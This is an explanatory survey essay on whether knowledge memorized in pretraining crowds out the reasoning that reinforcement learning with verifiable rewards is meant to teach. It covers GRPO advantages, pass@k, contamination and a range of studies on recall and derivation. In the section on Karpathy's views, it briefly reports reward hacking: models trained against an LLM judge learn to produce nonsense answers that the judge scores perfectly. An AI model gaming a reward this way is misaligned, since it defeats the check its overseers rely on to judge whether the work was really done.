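# Does memorized pretraining knowledge crowd out the reasoning that reinforcement learning is meant to teach?

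## How models memorize, how they are rewarded, and what the question asks

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus of web pages, books and code. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Much of these models' progress in mathematics and programming comes from combining the two stages.

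A model that memorized a problem and its answer during pretraining can earn the reward during reinforcement learning by repeating the answer. If only the answer is checked, repeating it earns the same reward as solving the problem. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether memorized material displaces the reasoning that reinforcement learning is meant to teach.

### What pretraining stores

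Pretraining works on tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. At each position in the corpus, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it minimizes the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). The resulting model is called the base model.

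This objective does not distinguish between facts, skills and plain copying. The best way to predict a passage that recurs word for word is to store it. A fact such as the height of Mount Everest appears in hundreds of different wordings, so storing the link between the mountain and the number helps more than storing any one sentence. A corpus contains far too many sums to list, so a network that has learned a procedure for adding will predict more digits correctly than one that has stored examples.

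*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured memorization in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The models had stored far more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, and larger models generally reproduced more. Counting passages with a few small errors revealed memorized text that a search for exact matches missed. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly exact passages of books from models in commercial use.

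Still, a model cannot keep exact copies of all its training text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Patel estimated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. That is enough to store some passages exactly, but far too little to store them all. Karpathy thinks the network keeps only a "hazy recollection" of the rest.

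Models also seem to learn facts and procedures from the corpus in different ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which of 5 million pretraining documents contributed most to the probability of a model's answers. These documents often contained the answer to a factual question, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, but almost never the answer to a calculation like (7 − 4) × 7. A document that helped with one calculation tended to help with others of the same type that used different numbers. The reasoning tasks were simple ones (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations).

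### Recall and derivation

A model can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in at least two ways. The answer, 5,050, appears in many books and web pages, usually with a story about the young Gauss, so the model can recall it just as it recalls the capital of France. It can also calculate the answer by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101.

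If the last number is 137 instead of 100, the pairing still works. It gives 68 pairs that each sum to 138, plus the 69 left in the middle, for a total of 9,453. The stored answer of 5,050 is now wrong, and so is a model that gives it.

Recall means producing an answer or a solution because the network stored it, or a near copy of it, from the training text. Derivation means reaching an answer by steps that would still work if the details of the problem were different. The distinction is less clear than it looks in the example. Derivation also draws on memory, since the model learned the pairing trick from text. Written steps do not prove that the model derived the answer, and changing the numbers is a better test than reading the steps, because a network can store a worked solution as easily as a bare answer.

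### From imitation to reward

Developers often put other stages between pretraining and reinforcement learning. One is mid-training, in which the network keeps predicting text, but on narrower and better data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase that mixes more specialized material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with some of the general corpus. *ReMiT* (2026) says that the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, usually falls quickly during this phase.

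In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 35.3% after pretraining to 83.3% after mid-training, before any reinforcement learning. The two tests used different prompt formats, so the size of the gain is not exact.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate solutions written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to check the model's own results. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, that SFT teaches form, while RLVR teaches judgment against a program. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

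RLVR trains a model in a repeating loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of an influential early reasoning model, describes one example. The model writes several attempts at the same problem; DeepSeek sampled 16 per question, for 32 questions at a time. A program then checks each attempt. In mathematics, it compares the final answer, which the model must put in a fixed place such as a box, with the known answer. In programming, it runs the code against test cases. A correct result earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. Training then updates the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, and the loop starts again with the slightly changed model.

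DeepSeek applied this to a base model without prior SFT for 10,400 steps. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. R1-Zero was also rewarded for putting its reasoning between tags, but not for the content of that reasoning. DeepSeek left the content unconstrained because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. As a result, a correct answer recalled from memory earns the same reward as one the model worked out.

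### Eight attempts at one problem

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. The score is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433, or −1.73. The two wrong answers together weigh as much as the six right ones, so the advantages add up to zero.

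If all eight attempts are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It also learns nothing when all eight are wrong, because every reward again equals the mean.

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
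| 6 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none are wrong |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update for a whole problem scales with the standard deviation of its group's results. For a given contrast between right and wrong attempts, the update is therefore largest when half the attempts succeed, even though a lone success in a group of eight gets a very large advantage. A group whose attempts all succeed or all fail produces no update. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts turns out this way with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about two thirds when p is 95%. The paper puts the share of such groups at 44% across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more problems until the batch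 is full.

If a model recalls the answer to a problem on every attempt, the reward produces no update under GRPO. The reward can reinforce recall only on problems where some attempts succeed and others fail, and on those problems a recalled answer scores exactly the same as a derived one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in a response receives the same advantage. When a memorized final number earns credit, the text before it therefore gets the same credit, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

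### Pass@k and contamination

Accuracy on a single attempt measures how reliable a model is, but a model that usually fails a problem may still be able to solve it. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a pass@1 of 5% on a problem therefore has a pass@64 of about 96%.

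Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k at large k to estimate the limit of what a model can solve. In mathematics, a model can guess a short numerical answer by luck when k is large enough, so Yue and colleagues checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. Luck matters much less in programming, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. In both domains, pass@k counts a correct solution whether the model recalled it or derived it.

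A benchmark is contaminated when its test problems, or near copies of them, are in a model's training data. Ruis and colleagues note that developers can no longer reasonably keep public benchmarks separate from trillions of tokens of training text, and that reworded test questions can get past filters that look for matching strings of words and still affect the score. But contamination does not prove that a model recalls a problem, because the model may have seen it once in training and retained nothing it can retrieve. Further experiments are therefore needed to determine what produced a high score on a contaminated test.

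### What "crowding out" can mean

The phrase covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

**Competition for reward** is the claim that recall earns the reward that derivation would otherwise have earned, so training strengthens recall instead. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a version of this hypothesis, in which training with spurious rewards, given regardless of correctness or even for wrong answers, activates the retrieval of stored answers and overrides more general reasoning. To test the claim, researchers need the same model before and after reinforcement learning, one set of problems that were in its pretraining data, and another set that could not have been. Larger gains on the first set would suggest recall. To show that recall had displaced derivation, researchers would also need a comparison run in which recall was unavailable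 and derivation improved more.

**Competition for capacity** is the possibility that stored facts use up parameters, or training, that reasoning could have used. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that isolated facts and multi-step reasoning examples compete for a fixed training budget, though in its small-scale experiments a mixture of the two did better than either alone. The claim does not depend on reinforcement learning. Testing it requires training networks of the same size from scratch, for the same length of time, on different amounts of factual material. The length of training also matters because of grokking, in which a network suddenly becomes accurate on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training cases.

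**Interference** happens when a model applies a stored pattern to a changed problem that the pattern doesn't fit, as when it answers 5,050, the sum of 1 to 100, to a question about the sum of 1 to 137. This can happen even when the model has the right method and plenty of capacity. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "knowledge-reasoning entanglement" for a related problem, and tries to reduce it by training networks on abstract, structured data before training them on ordinary text. A wrong answer to an altered problem is weak evidence of interference by itself, since the model may just be bad at problems of that sort. But if the model solves an unfamiliar problem of equal difficulty and fails the altered version of a famous one, the stored pattern probably caused the error.

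Researchers have taken three broad positions on whether memorized knowledge crowds out reasoning. Karpathy, in the interview with Patel, says that stored knowledge is probably holding networks back because they rely on it too much, and that they might do better with less of it. Ruis and colleagues' results support the opposite view, that models reason with procedures they learned from text, so their reasoning depends on what pretraining stored. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach. If so, it teaches little new reasoning for memory to crowd out.

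## The case that stored knowledge holds reasoning back

Karpathy's remark that networks rely too much on stored knowledge was part of a longer argument in his October 2025 interview with Patel. Earlier that year, Han, Pari and colleagues at MIT and Harvard had defended a similar view in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (2025). They argued that language models' reasoning is tied to their stored knowledge, and ran experiments to support the claim.

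### Karpathy's cognitive core

According to Karpathy, pretraining fills a network with knowledge and also makes it intelligent, and the two effects are unrelated. The internet is full of algorithmic patterns, and a network that learns to predict them develops internal procedures, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. Karpathy wants to keep these procedures and remove much of the knowledge, which would leave what he calls a cognitive core. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a shorter definition of the core as a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", and adds that people are already trying to build one.

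The cognitive core Karpathy proposes would look facts up. He compares text in the prompt to working memory and knowledge in the parameters to hazy recollection. A model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt, so he thinks it could do without most of its stored version of the book.

Karpathy guesses that a billion parameters would be enough for the core. He thinks the best models are far larger because most internet text is garbage and most of their capacity goes into memorizing it. When Patel suggested that the core might be smaller still, Karpathy conceded that it would need some basic knowledge, since a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. If thinking requires some knowledge, the two products of pretraining are related, and the dispute is about how much knowledge a model needs and what kind.

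Karpathy's main example is nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from start to finish. When eight processors train one network together, they must combine their updates. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but he wrote his own routine. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard component, and he blamed "too much memory" of the usual ways of doing things. This looks like interference, since his routine was in the code. But it is one programmer's experience, and the same models helped him rewrite another part of the project in Rust, a language that was fairly new to him but has plenty of public code for models to learn from.

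The complaint is also dated. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that in March 2026 Karpathy left a coding agent to work for two days on the training code of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. The software developer Simon Willison identifies the project as nanochat (Willison, 2026). By June, in a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy was writing that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". Tuning code against one measured score is easier than writing an unusual program from scratch, but the agent made progress on a project where earlier models had been little help.

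### Forgetting, and learning from one bit

Karpathy also argues from human memory. He considers it an advantage that people memorize badly, because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can reproduce a random string of characters after one or two passes, which no person can do. He thinks stored text distracts models. Patel added that young children forget almost everything that happens to them and yet learn languages easily. These are analogies and not evidence about networks, and Karpathy says elsewhere in the interview that he is wary of comparing models with animals, because evolution produced brains by a very different process.

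Karpathy doesn't expect reinforcement learning in its present form to fix the problem. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single bit of information. A person would review the solution to see which parts had helped. Developers could grade each step instead, but they would need another language model as the judge, and the model in training learns to produce bad answers that the judge scores highly. In one case he describes, solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh" received perfect scores. He still rates reinforcement learning above imitation, because it can discover solutions that no person has written down.

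The noise may do less damage than Karpathy suggests. Useless steps appear in failed attempts too, so the rewards and penalties for them tend to cancel out over many attempts. But more attempts will not average away the reward for a correctly memorized answer.

### Han and colleagues' experiments

Han and colleagues attribute the problem to next-token prediction. A network can often predict the next token from correlations with nearby tokens, without learning the procedure that produced the text. They argue that most internet text makes this worse because it gives results, such as 3 × 4 = 12, without the steps behind them.

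Han and colleagues take one of their examples from how programming languages number the items in a list. Python starts at 0, so the third item has index 2, while R and MATLAB start at 1. They cite earlier work in which many models kept counting from 0 when asked to write Python that counts from 1. The models had presumably seen both conventions, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses a controlled test in which a model predicts a function's output under Python's normal rule, then again for the same input with counting from 1. A model that passes only the first version is probably following a habit, although the second version also requires an extra step of translation.

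Han and colleagues ran their own experiments in two esoteric languages, which programmers invented as curiosities and hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract 1. To print the letter "h", a program has to build up to 104, the letter's numeric code. Befunge lays its commands out on a grid, and the program can run through them in any direction. Befunge also accepts text in quotation marks, which makes printing much easier. The prompts explained each language's rules and included worked examples.

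The table gives the percentage of correct programs, with ten worked examples for the printing tasks.

| Model | Brainfuck: print two letters | Brainfuck: sort five items | Brainfuck: copy five characters | Befunge: print two letters | Befunge: Fibonacci | Befunge: factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
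| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

These tasks are easy in Python. The test sets were uneven, with 676 printing problems in Brainfuck but only 15 factorial problems and one Fibonacci problem. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, was the exception among the models. Han and colleagues take its scores as a sign of what reinforcement learning can do. But o1 received that training after ordinary pretraining, so its Brainfuck results also count against the idea that pretraining leaves a model unable to learn to reason.

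### Training by reward from the start

Han and colleagues take their model for a better approach from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and became stronger. The two systems also differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a small 9×9 board. One agent learned from reward alone, while the other imitated games by 100 top players and then trained by reward, with a penalty for drifting from the imitated play. The reward-only agent won 66% of games when this penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict.

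Han and colleagues accept that both agents could end up playing equally well with unlimited training and no penalty. So the second agent did worse largely because of the penalty, not because of the human games themselves. But they argue that developers need the penalty for language models, which otherwise drift into gibberish that still earns reward.

They also trained a small Qwen model to pick out which of several vectors is at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When they first fine-tuned the model on answers without working and then applied reinforcement learning, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones. It had learned to answer at once and didn't return to working in steps during reinforcement learning. Memorized answers got in the way of reasoning here, but they came from narrow fine-tuning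 on the same task, and the model that did best on new questions had also been through ordinary pretraining.

Han and colleagues propose training with reward from the start. An untrained network can't learn language this way, because random strings from a vocabulary of some 40,000 tokens would almost never earn a reward. Their network would therefore begin with synthetic tasks that use only a few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. These would teach it what they call a reasoning prior, a set of general skills such as combining simple operations into complex ones. Developers would then enlarge the vocabulary step by step, keeping the middle layers and adapting the outer ones to natural language. Facts would go into a separate memory, and the reasoning network would see only a short stretch of text at a time and learn when to consult that memory. The version of the paper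 published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. Han and colleagues have not built the system, and they acknowledge that it would be expensive to train and that skills from synthetic tasks might not carry over to language.

### Whether the two can come apart

Han and colleagues also discuss the objection that knowledge and reasoning may be inseparable. Suppose a reader has to fill in whether someone with unbearably hot coffee is more likely to pour it into a porcelain cup or a metal one. A reader who answers "porcelain" might be remembering what people usually do or working out what hot metal would feel like, and it is hard to tell which. Han and colleagues reply that knowledge and reasoning can work together, and that storing the results of frequent reasoning is efficient. They ask only that a system be able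 to separate the two when it encounters something new.

That reply assumes that the procedures would still work without the knowledge, which is the point in dispute. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke doubts that they would, because people learn a technique from particular examples and generalize it only after using it many times. If a network's ability to use the technique depends on those examples, deleting them also deletes the ability. Goedecke does see the idea's appeal, since a Gemma model with 3 billion parameters scores about 65% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored about 44%. But MMLU also tests general knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning has been separated from facts.

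### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. Reasoning is general only if it still works in unfamiliar settings. (A definition.)
2. Pretraining gives a network both knowledge and problem-solving procedures. (Empirical, and well supported.)
3. Models fail in unfamiliar settings at problems they can solve in familiar ones. (Empirical, and true of the models Han and colleagues tested.)
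4. They fail because they lean on stored knowledge. (Empirical, and the main point in doubt.)
5. Reinforcement learning after pretraining does not cure this. (Empirical, with mixed evidence.)
6. A network could keep the procedures and lose most of the knowledge. (Empirical, and not something Karpathy or Han and colleagues have tested.)

If all six hold, a network with less stored knowledge, or one that learned to reason before acquiring it, should reason more generally.

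### What failure in an unfamiliar language proves

A model may write bad Brainfuck because it leans too much on Python or because it has had too little practice in Brainfuck. A good human programmer would also struggle to write it by hand without running it. Some of Han and colleagues' results fit lack of practice better. When Qwen2.5 Coder 32B had to print two letters in Befunge, its success rate rose from 8% with one worked example to 94% with ten, though its knowledge of Python was the same.

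Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several networks on the same amount of Brainfuck and different amounts of Python. If the networks with more Python did worse at Brainfuck, knowledge would be the cause. The work on esoteric languages includes no such experiment.

Han and colleagues tested models from 2024. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested newer ones on 80 problems in five esoteric programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but none solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language. Sharma and Chopra think the main reason is a lack of training text. They doubt that the problems were too hard, since AI systems had by then earned olympiad medals and solved open problems in mathematics. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the models did best in Befunge and scored zero in Whitespace, even though GitHub lists fewer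 projects for Befunge.

The errors are mixed evidence. In Brainfuck and Befunge, GPT-5.4 often wrote programs that ran but were off by one memory cell or turned in the wrong direction, as a beginner's might. In Whitespace, which allows only spaces, tabs and line breaks, it added English introductions and visible formatting even after an instruction not to, which looks more like interference from habit.

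*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files and run their programs any number of times.

| Language | Projects listed on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best result in EsoLang-Bench | GPT-5.4 as an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
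| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they don't claim that the languages were new to the agents. They found that the strongest agents often solved Brainfuck and Befunge problems by writing Python programs that generated the code. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

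The agents therefore relied heavily on their knowledge of a familiar language. A defender of Karpathy could reply that they avoided the unfamiliar language instead of mastering it, and the drop under the ban partly supports that reply. But 29 out of 80 (36%) is about six times GPT-5.4's best Brainfuck score in the earlier test, so being able to run and correct programs probably helped even without a generator.

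Sharma and colleagues also tried to help weaker agents. A written description of the generator strategy left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, but a small library of working helper code, which held no solutions to the test problems, raised it to 64. Sonnet benefited from more knowledge, but that knowledge was in its files, where Karpathy would want it, and not in its parameters. The weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

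## The case that reasoning is built from stored knowledge

Karpathy and Han et al. see most stored knowledge as a burden on reasoning, but on the opposing view, reasoning would have little to work with without it. To find the sum of 1 to 137 by pairing, a model has to know what a sum is, how to multiply, and that pairing is worth trying, all of which it learned from text. If any of this knowledge is missing, the derivation fails, however well the model combines steps.

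Reinforcement learning adds to this dependence because it can only reward attempts that the model makes. If a problem needs a theorem that the model doesn't know, all eight attempts in a group will usually fail, and under GRPO a group of failures produces no update. A model with less knowledge would start this training with fewer successes to learn from.

This view allows that some stored facts are useless for a given problem, as a phone number is for algebra. But nobody can tell in advance which facts a problem will require, and looking them up also takes knowledge, since a model needs some idea that a theorem exists before it can search for it. Karpathy partly agrees, conceding that the cognitive core would need some basic knowledge.

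### Single facts and worked chains

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to separate knowing a fact from knowing how to use it. They built an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations, in which each relation leads from any entity to exactly one entity. This gives 512 facts, such as "relation 3 leads from entity 12 to entity 40". Each problem gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network has to follow the relations in order and name the final entity.

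The network trained on a mixture of single facts and worked chains. All 512 facts appeared individually, but the chains, which showed every intermediate entity, used only some of them. Each test problem needed at least one fact that the network had seen by itself but never in a worked chain.

Training on a mixture of single facts and chains of facts produced better results on these problems than training on either alone. Learning to chain some facts also helped the network chain facts it had seen only individually.

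The best share of single facts generally rose as the chains got longer. Huang and colleagues call this surprising, since longer problems would seem to need more practice in reasoning. Their explanation is that a long chain teaches more about combining facts but also uses up more of a fixed training budget, which makes broad coverage of the facts harder to get. For a simplified, linear network they derive the best weight to put on single facts:

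weight = 1 ÷ (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L × (1 − q)

Here L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the share of facts that the worked chains leave out. If they leave out 30%, the best weight is about 0.54 for two-step chains, 0.60 for four steps and 0.64 for eight, and it never reaches two thirds. If they leave out 70%, the best weight for four steps falls to 0.52. The formula is an approximation for large worlds, and the full network followed the trend with a few exceptions.

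Huang and colleagues repeated the test in English, with 1,024 invented facts about 32 people, such as who someone's trainer is. Mixtures again performed best, and the best mixture for four-step questions had a larger share of single facts than the best mixture for two- or three-step questions.

Their last experiment was closer to real pretraining. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and worked solutions, then measured how badly it predicted the solutions to GSM8K problems. The error was 1.785 with web pages alone, 1.608 when worked solutions made up 20% of the text, and 7.513 with worked solutions alone. The last figure is so high mostly because the collection of solutions was small. The model went through it about 36 times, fitting the training text more closely while its predictions on GSM8K got worse. Mathematical web pages also contain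 plenty of reasoning, so this experiment doesn't separate facts from chains as cleanly as the artificial world does.

Worked solutions also helped more when they came early. In a shorter set of runs with the same total share of worked solutions, the error was 1.744 when they were included from the start and 2.411 when they all came in the last fifth of training. Han and colleagues also favor introducing reasoning early, but before knowledge, whereas these runs introduced the two together. None of these networks went through reinforcement learning, so the results don't directly show what a reward would strengthen.

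### Procedures learned from documents

The best-known evidence that real language models reason with procedures from their training text comes from a 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on a model's answers, meaning how much the probability of an answer would change if the document had been missing. They estimated this without retraining the model. They tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each on 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions.

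For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents that contained an intermediate result but ranked outside the top 500.

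The influential documents often showed the method instead. For a question about the slope of a line between two points, one highly ranked document was a JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates and divides. Documents with the slope procedure, in code or mathematics, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

The 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so the study could have missed a rare page with the exact answer, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums. A more important limit is that a document's influence mostly didn't carry over to questions of a different type. The models seem to have learned many separate procedures, which falls short of a general ability to reason. Code was also prominent among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely. Ruis and colleagues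 accept that a model can still retrieve an answer that appears often enough in its training data.

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Ruis co-wrote, showed that a model can learn to carry out a procedure after training on a description of it, with no worked example of that procedure. The model follows procedures learned this way less reliably than instructions in its prompt.

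*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found that coding models represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in. Models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python alone could also use those algorithms in other languages. Training in Python therefore helped with other languages, whereas Han and colleagues blamed familiar languages for bad habits in unfamiliar ones.

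Models that have already learned to reason can still lack procedures. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) split a public collection of worked solutions into 32 million entries, each with a small question and a short method for answering it. Three reasoning models could retrieve these methods while solving mathematics, science and programming problems. With the larger of two computing budgets, their accuracy was on average 19.5% higher than without retrieval, and 8.9% higher than when they used the same amount of computation on extra attempts. Retrieving ordinary documents helped reasoning models little and sometimes hurt them. Knowledge of methods therefore improved reasoning, though it came from an outside store of the kind Karpathy favours.

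Some of the follow-up work supports Han and colleagues. *Procedural Pretraining* reports that starting with abstract data improved later scores on common-sense questions. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), small models spent the first 1% of their training tokens on a symbolic task, tracking a stack of items in which the last one added is the first one removed. They later scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several facts, even though they predicted ordinary text about equally well. Mixing the symbolic task into ordinary text worked far less well, and putting it after pretraining gave no benefit. A network can apparently learn some general skill before it has any knowledge of the world. But the test questions were about the world, and the models needed billions of tokens of ordinary text before that skill helped with them.

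### Thinking in order to remember

Reasoning draws on what a model recalls, and models also recall more when they reason first.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on factual questions with written reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so there was nothing to break into steps. Reasoning still helped, and often helped more when the models had many attempts. It nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k on one set of questions. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

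Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on one question set rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, though filler never matched real reasoning over many attempts. The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts the model recalls as it reasons. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the prompt listed the earlier kings.

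Factual errors in the reasoning also carry over into the answers. On the first set of questions, answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains some of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

Reasoning helps mostly with facts that a model has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

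In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced models to leave their reasoning empty. Scores fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points across three models and two sets of factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, and from 80.9% to 25.9% on the competition problems in MATH.

Recall and reasoning are therefore partly the same skill. A model that lists nine kings to reach the tenth is recalling an answer stored in its parameters, but it gets there through intermediate steps. The much larger drop on MATH suggests that the overlap is only partial, and meaningless filler can hardly count as reasoning. Still, the overlap weakens the idea that the two abilities compete for the same reward, since training that improves one may improve the other.

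### What reward training does to recall

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, with a reward for correct answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) similarly trained three other models but told them to answer without any reasoning. They also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

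| Question set | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning (Ma and Hewitt) | Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 → 70.0 | 63.5 → 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 → 34.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 → 4.1 | 5.4 → 4.7 |

The columns aren't directly comparable because Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, while Yang and colleagues trained separately on each set, and the two papers scored answers differently. Both found a clear improvement on questions that models could sometimes answer and hardly any on SimpleQA, where correct answers were very rare before training. Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27% across their three models.

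The tested facts were absent from the training questions, so the models can't have learned them during reinforcement learning. They had already stored the facts and became better at producing them. After training, the models often did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before, and with 256 attempts the original models nearly caught up. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found for mathematics, where reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of solutions the original models could already reach.

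The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, and training on them alone gave about 83% of the full improvement. The model still contained some of the answers and occasionally produced them during training, when the reward could reinforce them.

These results give some support to the worry about competition for reward by showing that rewarding correct answers can strengthen recall in general, well beyond the rewarded facts. But they don't show that reasoning suffers. In the one relevant check, Ma and Hewitt's model did slightly better on MATH after its trivia training. However, its reasoning on trivia had not visibly improved. It was a little longer, and often the right answer just came up earlier.

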